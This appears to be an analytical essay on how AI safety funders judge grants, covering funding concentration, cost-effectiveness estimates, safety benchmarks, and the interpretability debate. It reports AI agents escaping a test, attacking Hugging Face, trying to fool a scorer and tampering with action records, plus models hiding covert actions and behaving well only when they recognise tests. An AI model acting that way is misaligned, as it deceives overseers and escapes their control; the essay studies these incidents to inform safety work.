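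Concentrated funding has advantages, though. A large foundation can employ specialists, and it can commit $160 million without waiting for a competitor or a committee to agree. It can see most of the field, so it can more easily notice when two groups are doing the same work. It also has a stronger reason than a small donor to fill gaps, because it can't assume that someone else will.

These are good arguments for letting one foundation make the largest and most urgent grants. They are weaker for small or unusual projects, where a second opinion takes little effort and a single reader can easily miss something. A dominant funder could keep most of the benefits by letting outsiders allocate part of its budget and promising not to overrule them. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025) is a smaller step. It publishes evaluators'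 recommendations beyond what Tallinn funded, so that other donors can act on them.

### Companies that pay for their own scrutiny

AI companies also pay outsiders to examine AI systems. The AI Safety Fund, which began in late 2023 with over $10 million, supports independent evaluations among other research. Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* lists the fund's backers as the Forum's founders (Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI) and several philanthropists, including Tallinn. The Meridian Institute, an outside body, managed the fund at first but announced in June 2025 that it was winding down.

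Evaluators paid by an AI company may soften their findings to keep the money. The company can also skew the research by choosing which questions to fund. It could let evaluators report honestly on whether its model helps people make weapons, but never pay anyone to study whether it should have released the model. Evaluations would then look well funded even though the questions that most threaten the company went unanswered.

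There are still good reasons to take AI companies' money. The companies create the risk, so it seems fair that they pay for the tests, and outsiders often need their cooperation to test a system properly. Pooling money from rivals weakens any one company's influence over the results. The arrangement is safer still if the companies commit the money for several years, an outside manager chooses the projects, and researchers can publish without the companies' permission.

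Donors who own shares in an AI company create a similar conflict, even if they never speak to the researchers. A group that depends on Anthropic's investors might go easy on Anthropic, and critics might also suspect it of being too hard on OpenAI. A second funder without such shares would help with both concerns, so money from governments or unrelated donors is especially valuable for investigations of companies.

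### Evaluators who think alike

Taking turns protects minority opinions only if some evaluators hold them. If Leo in the example shared all of Maya's views, evaluations and interpretability would get $300,000 each and theory would get nothing. The process would still have the same number of evaluators and meetings, and the evaluators' agreement might be mistaken for good evidence.

In 2021, most of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's evaluators thought in terms of effective altruism, and organisations that openly identified with the movement received most of the money, although the fund had no formal link to it. The Fairness Track was one way to bring in other views, but in 2025 its three evaluators directed only $1.8 million, about 5% of the total. Recruiting evaluators who disagree does little for the subfields they favour unless the funder also lets them direct a substantial share of the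 money.

One defence of like-minded evaluators is that they may agree because they know the subject. Someone who has spent years on AI risk should be better at spotting a useless project than someone chosen for a different background, and a panel that represents every opinion will fund some bad ideas. People who share assumptions can also work faster because they don't have to argue about whether the danger is real before every grant.

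That reply is convincing on questions where evaluators can find out whether they were right, such as whether a team can build a test in six months. It is much less convincing on whether alignment theory will matter in 2035, because nobody has been able to learn the answer from experience. A funder could reasonably use like-minded specialists to choose among interpretability projects, and a more varied group to decide how much funding interpretability should get.

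## Tracing a reduction in risk back to a grant

Funders could learn which subfields deserve more money if they knew which past grants had made a catastrophe less likely. A charity that hands out mosquito nets can compare deaths in villages with and without the nets. AI safety grants affect risk less directly. A grant pays for researchers' time, the researchers find something, a company or government acts on the finding, and that action lowers the risk.

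### What funders can see at each link

It is easy to check how much of researchers' time a grant paid for. A payroll shows that the grant employed ten people for a year, but not what those people would have done otherwise.

Most findings outside AI companies are public, but their value is much less clear. Resolution, a new alignment organisation, writes in *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* that it will either speed up progress towards alignment methods that deserve more confidence or find evidence of why alignment is hard. Either result could be worth the money. But if its researchers report that alignment is hard, Coefficient Giving will need a way to tell an important negative result from a failed project.

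Funders can see only part of how the work they fund is adopted. According to Manifund, Google DeepMind and Anthropic use Neuronpedia, a set of interpretability tools first funded by a $2,500 grant. A funder can confirm that the companies use the tools by asking, but this doesn't show that either company has trained or released a model differently as a result.

Companies also keep many of the relevant facts private. In the summer of 2026 Redwood Research and METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, each sent a researcher into OpenAI to examine how it monitors its own AI agents. They found several new flaws, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions, according to Reuters' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. The public got only a summary of the 61-page report that OpenAI received, and the company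 had the right to redact that summary. OpenAI says it has fixed every flaw that affected its production safeguards. The reviewers haven't verified this, though it is the most important fact in the case, and few cases of adoption are documented even this well.

No one can observe the final link, from adoption to lower risk. If no catastrophe happens, the grant may have prevented one, or there may have been none to prevent. Suppose a grant lowers the chance of catastrophe from 10% to 9.997%. To detect that difference by counting catastrophes, a statistician would need more than a billion worlds with the grant and as many without it.

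Near misses are the closest thing to a track record. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents escaped from a test and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. NPR's *Why are the people building the most powerful AI so worried* (2026) quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR, who helped investigate and wrote that, compared with incidents six months earlier, the attack felt "more than 50% of the way" to a full AI takeover. Her opinion is well informed, but nobody can check her estimate because no AI takeover has happened.

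Another problem with counting near misses is that people have to notice them. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI didn't know about the breach until a week after it happened. If companies report fewer incidents next year, their systems may be safer or their monitoring may be missing more. Better monitoring could also increase the number of reported incidents even if the danger has fallen.

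### An estimate for a $10 million grant

Nobody can measure the whole chain, so a funder has to estimate it. Here is an invented example for a $10 million grant to one subfield.

| Factor | Value | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of an AI catastrophe | 10% | 10% |
| Share of that risk the subfield could address | 20% | 2% |
| Share of the addressable risk that doubling the subfield's effort would remove | 5% | 0.1% |
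| Part of a doubling that $10 million buys | one tenth | 0.01% |
| Part of the effect that depends on this grant | 30% | 0.003% |

The grant lowers the chance of catastrophe by 0.003 percentage points. At that rate, a full percentage point costs about $3.3 billion. (If returns are logarithmic, $10 million buys a tenth of a doubling in a subfield that now spends about $140 million.)

Every number in the table is a guess. Suppose each could be wrong by a factor of three in either direction, so that the 5%, for instance, could be anything from 1.7% to 15%. If all five were wrong in the same direction, the answer would be off by a factor of 243. Independent errors partly cancel out, however, and for $n$ such factors the combined uncertainty is about

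$3^{\sqrt{n}}$

With five factors, the estimate could be off by a factor of about 12 in either direction. The grant would then lower the risk by between 0.00026 and 0.035 percentage points, so reducing the risk by a full percentage point would cost between about $290 million and $39 billion.

Even the bottom of that range would justify the grant in absolute terms. If a life is valued at $10 million, a cut of 0.00026 percentage points in the chance that all Americans die is worth almost $9 billion. Someone who accepts these ranges can therefore be sure that the grant is worth its cost, even without knowing its effect to within a factor of ten.

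Judging whether the money would do more good in another subfield is harder. The overall risk cancels out because it is the same for both subfields, but each subfield has four other uncertain factors. With eight uncertain factors, the comparison could be off by a factor of about 22 in either direction. If each factor's estimate has a 90% chance of being within threefold of the true value, a grant that looks twice as good as its rival has about a 64% chance of being better, and one that looks five times as good has about an 80% chance. A funder with uncommitted money should still pick the grant that looks better, but a 64% chance is a poor reason to close one team to pay for another.

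Two grants in the same subfield share the first three factors. They differ only in how much each adds to the subfield's effort and how much would have happened anyway, so the uncertainty falls to a factor of about nine. Grantmakers therefore have good reason to trust their choices among interpretability projects more than their choice between interpretability and governance.

A factor of three is probably optimistic. Cook and Corlouer's model and Jones's baseline differ by a factor of about 300,000 on the cost of reducing risk by a point, and someone who accepts Jones's inputs would reject the grant.

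### What would have happened anyway

The last factor in the table, 30%, is the grant's counterfactual share. Funders can investigate it more easily than the other factors because it concerns people and money rather than future catastrophes. It is below 100% partly because another funder might have paid. In 2023, for example, Manifund's regrantors gave $335,000 to Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, after Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund had given it $2 million. Manifund counts this funding among its successes but finds it less exciting than some of the others because Apollo might have raised the money elsewhere.

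But a grant that replaces another funder's money frees that money for other work. Suppose there is a 70% chance that someone else would have paid for the project, and that they now spend their money on work half as valuable. The grant deserves credit for 30% of the effect plus half of the other 70%, or 65% in total. This raises the estimate from 0.003 percentage points, which is correct only if the freed money achieves nothing, to 0.0065.

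Funders who try too hard to avoid paying for projects that others would fund can leave good projects with nothing. Manifund's post *When you donate can matter more than where* calls this "funder chicken", where each funder holds back in the hope that another will pay. One reader of the post recalled that evaluators at the Survival and Flourishing Fund were less likely to support a project if they expected Coefficient Giving to fund it.

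The researcher might also have done the same work elsewhere. In October 2023 a Manifund regrantor paid Rob Long, who studies AI consciousness, $7,200 for five weeks of research so that he didn't have to spend the time applying for jobs. A year later he founded Eleos AI, which has raised more than $2 million and carried out welfare evaluations of an Anthropic model. Long calls the grant "absolutely clutch". How much credit it deserves for Eleos depends on whether he would otherwise have dropped the subject, returned to it later or founded the organisation anyway, and even Long can only guess.

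Recipients' testimony is also biased, because they have good reason to speak well of their funders. A funder could get better evidence by following up the applicants it narrowly rejected. If most of them did the same work with money from elsewhere, its grants probably made less difference than it thought. Choosing among borderline applicants by lottery would make the comparison between funded and rejected applicants fairer.

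When several funders support one organisation, the credit they claim can add up to more than the organisation achieved. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* names Coefficient Giving, Schmidt Sciences and the Survival and Flourishing Fund among FAR.AI's principal supporters, and each could list the same papers as its own achievement.

Suppose a laboratory needs $10 million and two funders give $5 million each. If neither would have paid more, each can truthfully say that the laboratory wouldn't exist without it, and their claims add up to 200% of the credit. If either would have covered the full amount, neither made the difference, and the claims add up to zero. Giving each funder half the credit brings the total to 100% in both cases, which is convenient for reporting, but it is a bad guide to deciding what to fund next because in the second case one of the funders should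 have spent its $5 million elsewhere.

Pooled funds such as Britain's Alignment Project need similar care. According to the AI Security Institute, the project's backers include governments, foundations and companies such as Anthropic and Amazon Web Services. OpenAI added $7.5 million in February 2026, about 22% of the £27 million total. According to Business Today's *OpenAI commits $7.5 million to independent AI alignment research fund*, OpenAI said its money would increase the number of approved projects without changing how the fund selects them. At the average grant size, OpenAI's contribution pays for about 13 more projects. If the fund picks the best projects first, OpenAI's money paid for the 13 that would otherwise have just missed out, so OpenAI can't claim 22% of the credit for the fund's best project.

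### Counting years of research

One way to avoid estimating the whole chain is to measure an earlier link. In 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a research and field-building nonprofit, published models that measured programmes in quality-adjusted research years, or QARYs. One QARY is a year's work by a research scientist of standard ability on adversarial robustness, the study of how models withstand deliberate attack. The models multiply each year of anyone else's work by three weights:

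$\text{QARYs} = \text{years} \times \text{type of researcher} \times \text{ability} \times \text{relevance of the topic}$

For example, if a student's hour is worth a tenth of a scientist's and the topic is twice as relevant as robustness, a year of the student's work counts as 0.2 QARYs. A programme's benefit is the expected number of QARYs with the programme minus the expected number without it. The table shows some of the results.

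| Programme | Cost | QARYs added | QARYs per $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atlas, a student fellowship | $9,000,000 | 43 | 4.7 |
| Student group | $350,000 | 50 | 140 |
| Trojan Detection Challenge, a research competition | $65,000 | 26 | 390 |
| Workshop at NeurIPS, a machine learning conference | $110,000 | 360 | 3,300 |
| Prize for research on power aversion (hypothetical) | $50,000 | 490 | 9,900 |
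| Social event at NeurIPS | $5,200 | 150 | 29,000 |

The last row puts the cost of research produced through a social event at about $35 per scientist-year. That is hard to believe, and the Center didn't ask anyone to take the numbers literally. *Cost-effectiveness of student programs for AI safety research* says that most of the assumptions came second-hand after "a short moment of thought", and that staff then adjusted them to fit together. Staff hadn't discussed the inputs for Atlas with its main organisers.

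The hypothetical prize shows how much the weights matter. It copies the Trojan Detection Challenge except that it offers $15,000 less in awards and has a more relevant topic, yet it produces 19 times as many QARYs. The modellers had to judge how relevant each topic was before they could calculate QARYs. A funder who uses QARYs to decide which subfield deserves more money will therefore get an answer that mostly reflects those judgements. The method works better for comparing two programmes that recruit people to the same subfield.

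The results also depend on when the research happens. The Center valued research a year from now 20% less than research today, partly because people who join a small field early can influence its direction. At that rate, one year of research today is worth as much as six years of research done eight years from now, roughly when today's undergraduates would finish their doctorates. Someone who thinks research will become 20% more valuable each year, because scientists will have better models to study, would value a year of research today the same as only 0.23 years then. Moving from the first view to the second makes training students about 26 times as valuable relative to helping working researchers.

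QARYs assign no value to the work of politicians or lobbyists, as the Center acknowledges. Advocacy would score zero however many laws it changed, so the method can't show how advocacy compares with research.

More recent public accounts tend to count money. In September 2026 Coefficient Giving listed its rising commitments and described the dollar figures as a proxy for how many promising opportunities it was finding. Counting money avoids the need to invent weights for ability and relevance, but it measures only the funding, not any reduction in risk that results.

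### Benchmarks as a measure of results

A benchmark is a standard set of tasks on which researchers score AI models. Scores on a safety benchmark may rise because AI companies train more capable models every year. If the scores would have risen without a grant, a funder can't treat the improvement as evidence that the grant worked.

Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, tested how closely safety scores track general ability. They scored 26 chat models on 12 capability benchmarks, covering subjects such as mathematics and medicine, and put the results in a table $B$. They then found the single weighted combination of benchmarks, $PC_1$, that captured the most variation between models. It accounted for about 71% of the variation. Each model $i$ got a capabilities score,

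$C_i = (B \cdot PC_1)_i$

and the team compared how these scores and each safety benchmark ranked the same models. A correlation of 100% would mean identical rankings. They treated anything below 40% as low.

Two popular measures of alignment with human preferences failed the test. MT-Bench, which grades answers to 80 conversation questions, had a 78.7% correlation with capabilities. That was higher than the average correlation among the capability benchmarks, which was 67.5%. Chatbot Arena, where people choose between the answers of two anonymous models, had a 62.1% correlation with capabilities.

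More capable models may well be safer in some ways, such as misunderstanding fewer instructions. If so, philanthropists have a reason to leave those problems to companies, which improve capabilities without philanthropic help. As Ren and colleagues point out, a low correlation with capabilities doesn't prove that a benchmark is good. Random scores would also have a low correlation with capabilities.

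Later researchers asked whether safety benchmarks at least agree with each other. *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026) reused the 2024 data for the benchmarks that had passed. Many of them barely correlated, although three tests of jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's safeguards) agreed closely. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) examined 56 benchmarks and similarly found that safety benchmarks with the same label didn't rank models consistently, whereas capability benchmarks with the same label did. The paper doesn't treat this as proof of poor design, because one safety label may cover several properties.

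*Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) compared three benchmarks for AI agents on the same 18 models. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, scored as the safest on AgentHarm, which measures how much of a harmful task an agent completes. A model too weak to finish the task can therefore score as well as one that refuses. On R-Judge, which asks models to spot unsafe behaviour in records of other agents, Llama-3.1-8B was the worst at recognising harmless records. A funder could reach opposite verdicts on the same grant depending on which of these two benchmarks they used.

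Wang and colleagues also found that a program that answers "unsafe" every time would score 0.69 on R-Judge's main measure, higher than five of the 21 real models they tested. When they compared only seven models, doing well on AgentHarm seemed to go with misjudging harmless records on R-Judge, at a correlation of −0.64, but with 18 models the correlation was +0.02.

Many benchmarks would give a funder little warning of such problems. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) cites a review by Bean and colleagues in which only 16% of benchmarks used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) reports that 68% of the safety benchmarks it reviewed tested only single exchanges with a model, whereas agents can work on a task for days.

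Funders can still use benchmarks if they hold capability fixed. Researchers who have invented a training method can apply it to one copy of a model, leave another copy alone, and compare the two on several tests. A clear difference would show that the method changed the model's behaviour in those tests, but not whether companies will use it or whether it will work on much stronger models.

### Timaeus and the $160 million

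In August 2023 four Manifund regrantors gave Timaeus $143,000 to get started. Timaeus planned a six-month project on developmental interpretability, which studies how a model's inner structure forms during training. The Survival and Flourishing Fund gave Timaeus $455,000 later that year, and Coefficient Giving added two grants worth $3.5 million in 2025. In June 2026 Timaeus announced that it was merging into Resolution, which won the $160 million grant.

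Manifund treats this history like an investment in a start-up. It credits Timaeus with 20% of Resolution's grant, or $32 million. Dividing that by the roughly $600,000 Timaeus raised in 2023 gives a 53-fold return. On that basis, the $143,000 is now worth $7.6 million, more than the $5.2 million Manifund has spent on regranting since it began.

The result depends heavily on giving Timaeus 20% of the credit. Manifund considers that share conservative, because about half of Resolution's founding team seems to come from Timaeus and the rest from Britain's AI Security Institute. But Coefficient Giving's account of the grant names only Geoffrey Irving, who leads Resolution and came from the institute. The first grant repays the whole regranting budget only if Timaeus deserves at least 14% of the credit. At 5%, the grant would be worth $1.9 million.

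Part of the $160 million is also uncertain, because Resolution says that $52 million depends on how well hiring goes and how much computing it needs. If only the other $108 million counts, a 20% share makes the first grant worth slightly less than the regranting budget.

A more basic problem is that the calculation measures money raised, which is a cost. Investors in a start-up eventually learn whether customers will pay for its product, but Resolution's grant doesn't show whether alignment theory will reduce risk. The grant is evidence of promise, because it shows that Coefficient's staff, who presumably looked at the work carefully, think highly of the team. But if Coefficient is overpaying for theory, early funders of theorists will still score well on this measure.

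The grant also made less difference than the story suggests. Jesse Hoogland, who founded Timaeus, says Manifund's support let the team start "months earlier" than it otherwise would have. Starting earlier is valuable when AI is advancing quickly, which is a good argument for fast early grants. But if Timaeus would have started a few months later anyway, the grant should get credit for those months rather than for a fifth of Resolution.

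Manifund chose this example after it knew the outcome. The calculation partly accounts for failed grants by comparing one success with the cost of the whole programme, but a success can still come from luck. If 100 small grants each had a 1% chance of leading to a huge grant for reasons the grantmaker couldn't have foreseen, there would be a 63% chance of at least one such success. Programmes without one would have no reason to publish a calculation.

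The Timaeus story is best treated as a reason to examine every grant, which would give better evidence of regrantors' skill. Manifund publishes a list of all its regrants, so an outsider could score everything from 2023 without knowing which projects later raised money. Regrantors could also write down what they expect from each grant when they make it. If their favourites did better than the grants they were unsure about, that would suggest skill.

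### Redwood Research and the Hugging Face breach

Redwood received $36 million from Coefficient Giving in November 2025. Eight months later, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, and OpenAI asked METR and Redwood to study what the agents had done. Stan describes the $36 million as "the grant that bought the investigation".

That description gives the grant too much credit. According to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, the investigators were two people from METR and Redwood's chief scientist, Ryan Greenblatt, who was working under contract to METR. They spent six days on site at OpenAI and took no payment from it. They published their report on 26 August, about five weeks after OpenAI identified its agents as responsible for the incident on 20 July. Even if Greenblatt's time costs $1 million a year, five weeks of it comes to less than $100,000, about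 0.3% of the grant.

Coefficient had, in effect, paid for Redwood to be ready. Redwood had already spent years studying models that pretend to be aligned and ways to control untrustworthy ones, so it had someone who could interpret the agents' recorded reasoning at short notice. Earlier grants helped build that expertise. Open Philanthropy gave Redwood $9.42 million in 2021, followed by $10.7 million over 18 months, so only part of the credit belongs to the 2025 grant.

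Forlini reports that the investigation found the agents could already produce the test answers and were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. Media reports had commonly described the attack as an attempt to cheat on a cybersecurity test, and a company that believed them might only guard its answer keys better. The finding is useful because it gives the company a reason to check whether agents are tampering with the records of their own actions, as some of these agents did. The investigators examined only the week from 7 to 13 July, the period OpenAI had asked them to cover.

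Much of this might have become public without Redwood. METR supplied two of the three investigators, and its donors can also claim credit for the report. One of them, the Audacious Project, provided about $17 million, according to METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024). Hugging Face and OpenAI published their own accounts of the attack, and OpenAI had also brought in the security company CrowdStrike to check its understanding of what the agents did (OpenAI, 2026).

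Coefficient Giving's Alexander Berger told Smith that this kind of infrastructure "clearly would not exist without philanthropic support". He has an interest in saying so, but he is probably right, since both groups depend on donors. But his claim is about philanthropy as a whole. A funder setting the size of the next grant needs to know whether Redwood would have contributed just as much in July with $20 million instead of $36 million, and Berger's claim doesn't answer that.

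OpenAI says it has since improved its monitoring and the isolation of models during testing. In November it agreed to give METR, Apollo Research and two other groups deep access to its systems. The investigation probably contributed to these changes, but OpenAI had other reasons to act. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California had just sued the company over the breach and other incidents, and that OpenAI linked the new assessments to its commitments under a White House accord.

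Suppose, using invented numbers, that all these changes lower the chance of catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points. If Redwood's part in the investigation accounts for 2% of that reduction, the $36 million reduced risk at a cost of $18 billion per percentage point. If it accounts for 10%, the cost was $3.6 billion per point. Nothing in the public record rules out either share, and both figures leave out everything else Redwood did with the money.

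The next evidence may come from METR, which will assess OpenAI's monitoring again under the November agreement. If METR checks whether the flaws from the summer are gone, funders will no longer have to rely on OpenAI's own claim that it fixed them.

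## Which kinds of technical research to favour

Funders can rarely show that a past grant lowered risk, so they choose among kinds of technical research mostly by weighing arguments about how each is supposed to help and whether someone else would do it anyway. Interpretability is a good test case for these arguments because well-known researchers have publicly argued for spending both more and less on it, and one leading team has changed its mind.

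### The case for more interpretability

*The Urgency of Interpretability*, an April 2025 essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, makes the case for more interpretability research. Amodei argues that developers grow a model more than they design it, so they can't say precisely why it produces a given output. They can test it by talking to it, but a deceptive model would give reassuring answers. He wants something like a medical scan that would examine a model's internal activity and reveal a tendency to lie or seek power.

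The main obstacle is that a single artificial neuron usually responds to many unrelated concepts. Researchers therefore train a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, to rewrite a model's activity as a combination of "features", only a few of which are active at once. Many features match recognisable ideas. Anthropic found more than 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized model, but Amodei thinks even a small model may contain a billion or more concepts, which would mean Anthropic had found about 3% at most.

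Researchers can also turn a feature up or down to see what changes, or trace how one feature triggers another. In one exercise, a team at Anthropic planted a fault in a model, and several other teams found it, some with the help of interpretability tools. One of the researchers later pointed out that searching text by meaning had also worked well, so the exercise was weaker evidence for interpretability than it first seemed.

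Amodei would bet strongly that interpretability will allow reliable diagnosis within 5 to 10 years, but he thought AI systems equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive as soon as 2026 or 2027. Whether extra money helps depends on how those dates compare. The midpoint of his range for diagnosis, 7.5 years, falls in late 2032. In Cook and Corlouer's model, doubling a year's budget speeds up research by 23%, so doubling interpretability funding from the start would have brought that date forward to mid-2031. This would matter a great deal if dangerous systems arrived early in 2032. It would still be too late if they arrived in 2027, and would make little difference if they arrived in 2045.

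Amodei replies that every advance helps people find some faults, so the race isn't all or nothing. That is fair, but the case for more funding then depends on what partial progress is good for.

His essay also gives donors a reason to spend less on interpretability. Anthropic hopes to gain a commercial advantage from it, especially in industries where customers want explanations for decisions, and Amodei urges competitors to invest for the same reason. If they do, companies will pay for much of the work. He adds that academics and independent researchers can study many parts of the subject without huge computing resources. Donors' money probably achieves the most when it funds these researchers.

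### The case for less

*Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* (Charbel-Raphaël, 2023) argues that other methods would probably work better for almost everything people hope to do with interpretability. For example, to find out whether a model will deceive people, testers can prompt it, attack it, or study a small model they have trained to deceive.

He also doubts that a list of features would show whether a model is dangerous. A feature that responds to pictures of guns could belong to a model that plans violence or to one that only recognises guns. A deceptive model may not be thinking about deception when researchers look, because it might behave well whenever someone is watching and start planning only when it gets an opportunity.

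Charbel-Raphaël also thought too many beginners were choosing interpretability, though he was less sure about senior researchers. In June 2023, 14 of the 16 research projects at the end of ARENA, a training course for safety researchers, were on interpretability. That figure is three years old, and ARENA has since broadened its course, so it's poor evidence of how crowded interpretability is today.

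Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025), in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, criticise the attempt to explain a model's behaviour through specific neurons and circuits. They point out that meteorologists don't forecast the weather by tracking molecules. They also doubt that anyone can compress the behaviour of an advanced model, whose weights fill terabytes, into a paragraph without losing the rare cases where danger often lies.

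Hendrycks and Hiscott also list disappointing results. One method for highlighting the parts of an image that mattered to a model gave almost the same picture after researchers replaced layers of the model with random values. Google DeepMind researchers spent months finding the neurons that a 70-billion-parameter model used for one task, but their explanation got worse when the format of the task changed slightly. Hendrycks and Hiscott call the returns so far "roughly nonexistent" and want the field to spend less.

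The compression argument is persuasive against trying to explain a model completely. But a safety team may need to answer only one question, such as whether the model has detected that it is being tested. The poor track record is evidence about particular methods, so it lowers the value of further funding only if the money would go to those methods. Hendrycks favours "representation engineering", which looks for patterns across many neurons and uses them to change a model's behaviour. He has worked on it himself, so he has an interest in the comparison. Representation engineering also involves looking inside models, so a funder could follow his advice without cutting interpretability as a whole.

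### How Google DeepMind's team changed course

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on Google DeepMind's interpretability team compared sparse autoencoders with a linear probe, which needs far fewer resources. They tested how well each detected harmful requests, including ones that users had disguised to get round a model's safeguards. A linear probe is a classifier that takes a weighted sum of the model's internal activity and learns the weights from labelled examples. The team trained its classifiers on 4,046 examples and tested them on 3,850 others, which included new kinds of disguise.

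The probe was almost perfect, even on the new disguises. A classifier that used one autoencoder feature couldn't fit even the training examples. One that used about 20 features could, but did distinctly worse than the probe on the new disguises. Adapting the autoencoder to chat data closed only about half the gap.

Autoencoders did help the team notice flaws in its data, such as formatting differences between harmful and harmless requests. But *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) found that simpler methods could reveal such flaws too.

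In March 2025 the team cut back its work on autoencoders and speculated that the field was putting too much into them. Smith and colleagues said their own result alone wouldn't have made them change course, but other groups had reported similar failures. The team still expected autoencoders to be useful in some situations, particularly for exploring unexplained behaviour.

By December the team had also narrowed its aims. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) describes a move away from complete reverse-engineering towards problems where researchers can test their progress with today's models. According to Wiblin, Nanda now thinks the most ambitious version of the project is "probably dead", after the field grew from a handful of researchers to hundreds.

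The team's main example comes from Anthropic, whose Claude Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved in 0% of the company's existing alignment tests. As *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* explains, the model had become better at recognising tests and behaved well when it did. Researchers found a pattern in its internal activity associated with recognising tests. When they partly suppressed this pattern, the rate of misbehaviour rose to about 8%.

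This example is a good reply to the critics, because interpretability researchers partly repaired a test that a company needed before releasing a model. But because the method was simple, the example supports paying people who can use such tools quickly, and is much weaker evidence for funding attempts to map a whole model. If cheap tools keep working, interpretability researchers may also achieve more without a much larger budget.

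*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* warns that researchers who judge their work by results on practical tasks will keep whichever methods beat simple alternatives and give up on understanding. The risk is real, but Google DeepMind argued only that more researchers should take the practical approach than do now. Someone can agree with that and still want a few groups to pursue the original goal of understanding.

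### What the evidence of 2026 changes

Recent work has further weakened the case for sparse autoencoders. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* tested them on artificial data whose true features were known. Three of four leading designs recovered only 7% to 9% of those features, although they accounted for about 71% of the variation in the data. An autoencoder can therefore reproduce activity fairly well and still miss most of the features behind it. Real models may differ from the artificial data, but nobody can run the same check on them because their true features are unknown.

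In May 2026, Anthropic published a method meant to translate a model's internal activity into words. In an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, it indicated that the model thought it was being tested in 16% to 26% of benchmark transcripts, but in under 1% of real use. Anthropic followed this in July with a paper on verbalizable representations, roughly the internal states that words can express.

Translations like these bear on Charbel-Raphaël's claim that people can usually do better without interpretability. If a model recognises a test but never mentions it, someone who reads only its output has little evidence that it did. However, *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* warns that the translating system can invent thoughts, and that nobody can trace which part of the activity produced a given sentence. A funder could pay researchers to plant known faults in models and check whether the translations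 reveal them. That may be a better use of the next grant than developing another translation method.

The main alternative to studying a model's internal activity is to read what it writes. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and a person or another model can check it for signs of a harmful plan. In 2023 Charbel-Raphaël expected this to be far easier than studying internal activity. He gave roughly a 60% chance to a set of hypotheses under which the first very capable models would do their dangerous planning in readable English. Fabien Roger, who had proposed those hypotheses, gave them 20%.

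In September 2026 OpenAI reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model, is less easily monitored. Monitoring a model's internals is more valuable when monitoring its written reasoning catches less. For example, if a monitor that reads the reasoning catches 90% of sabotage attempts and a probe of the model's internals catches 40% of the rest, the probe raises the share caught by 4 percentage points. If the first monitor catches only 50%, the same probe adds 20 points.

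OpenAI's finding therefore raises the value of probes and other internal monitors that take little compute, and of research on keeping written reasoning readable. Arb Research notes that monitoring written reasoning works only if it reflects what the model is doing, and that training can teach a model to disguise this. The finding raises the value of mapping every circuit by less, because that work is slow and unlikely to be ready in time to replace a failing monitor.

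These results support moving money within interpretability more than they support raising or cutting its total funding. The case for more money is weakest for sparse autoencoders and strongest for practical monitoring. None of the results measures the effect of another $10 million for interpretability against the same sum for control or robustness.

### Work that companies would pay for anyway

Donors often hear that they should leave research that improves products to companies. The usual example is training from human feedback. People compare pairs of answers from a model, a second model learns to predict which answer they will prefer, and the developer trains the first model to give answers that the second rates highly.

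Paul Christiano, Jan Leike and others published an influential version of reinforcement learning from human feedback in 2017. The technique was a safety research topic for years and is now a standard step in making commercial chatbots. The number of papers published each year on it and closely related methods rose from 25 in 2021 to 1,777 in 2025.

A donor who funded ordinary work on adjusting models after their initial training would add little today. If companies spend about $300 million a year on this, another $3 million would increase spending by 1%. If returns are logarithmic, a dollar would do a hundredth as much good there as in an equally valuable subfield that receives $3 million a year.

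Companies have less reason to pay for research that helps their rivals just as much. Each would benefit from a theory of how agents of any design might fail, so each has a reason to wait for somebody else to fund it.

A company may also stop working on a safety problem once its product is good enough to sell. In September 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research reported a training method that cut models' covert actions about thirtyfold without eliminating them. If a model had acted covertly in one task out of 1,000, that cut would lower the rate to one in 30,000, which is 100 covert actions a day for a model doing 3 million daily tasks. Customers might never notice these, so donors could reasonably fund work on removing them.

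Arb Research judged in its 2025 review that Chinese AI companies often neglected even everyday safeguards and released their models' weights immediately after training. Donors can't assume that these companies will repeat research done at Anthropic, but they can pay to make safety methods public and easy to adopt.

The rule also has to account for timing. A donor who refused to fund human feedback research in 2017 because it might one day improve products would have missed the period when a small grant could make the most difference.

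### Safety research that speeds up AI

Some safety research also makes AI systems more powerful or quicker to deploy. For example, a cleaning robot that occasionally injures babies would be hard to sell. Fixing the fault makes the robot safer, but it also creates a market for robots and encourages companies to build more capable ones.

Whether that is good on balance depends partly on how failures change as systems improve. If failures gradually become more serious, people should learn something about strong systems from repairing weak ones. If a new and much worse kind of failure appears suddenly, the early repairs may only have helped companies reach it sooner.

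A funder can at least compare how much a project reduces risk directly with how much it increases risk by speeding up AI development. For example, a project might lower the chance of catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points but bring dangerous systems forward by a month. It is still worthwhile if other researchers would have used that month to cut the chance by 0.05 points, but it does harm if they would have cut it by 0.2 points.

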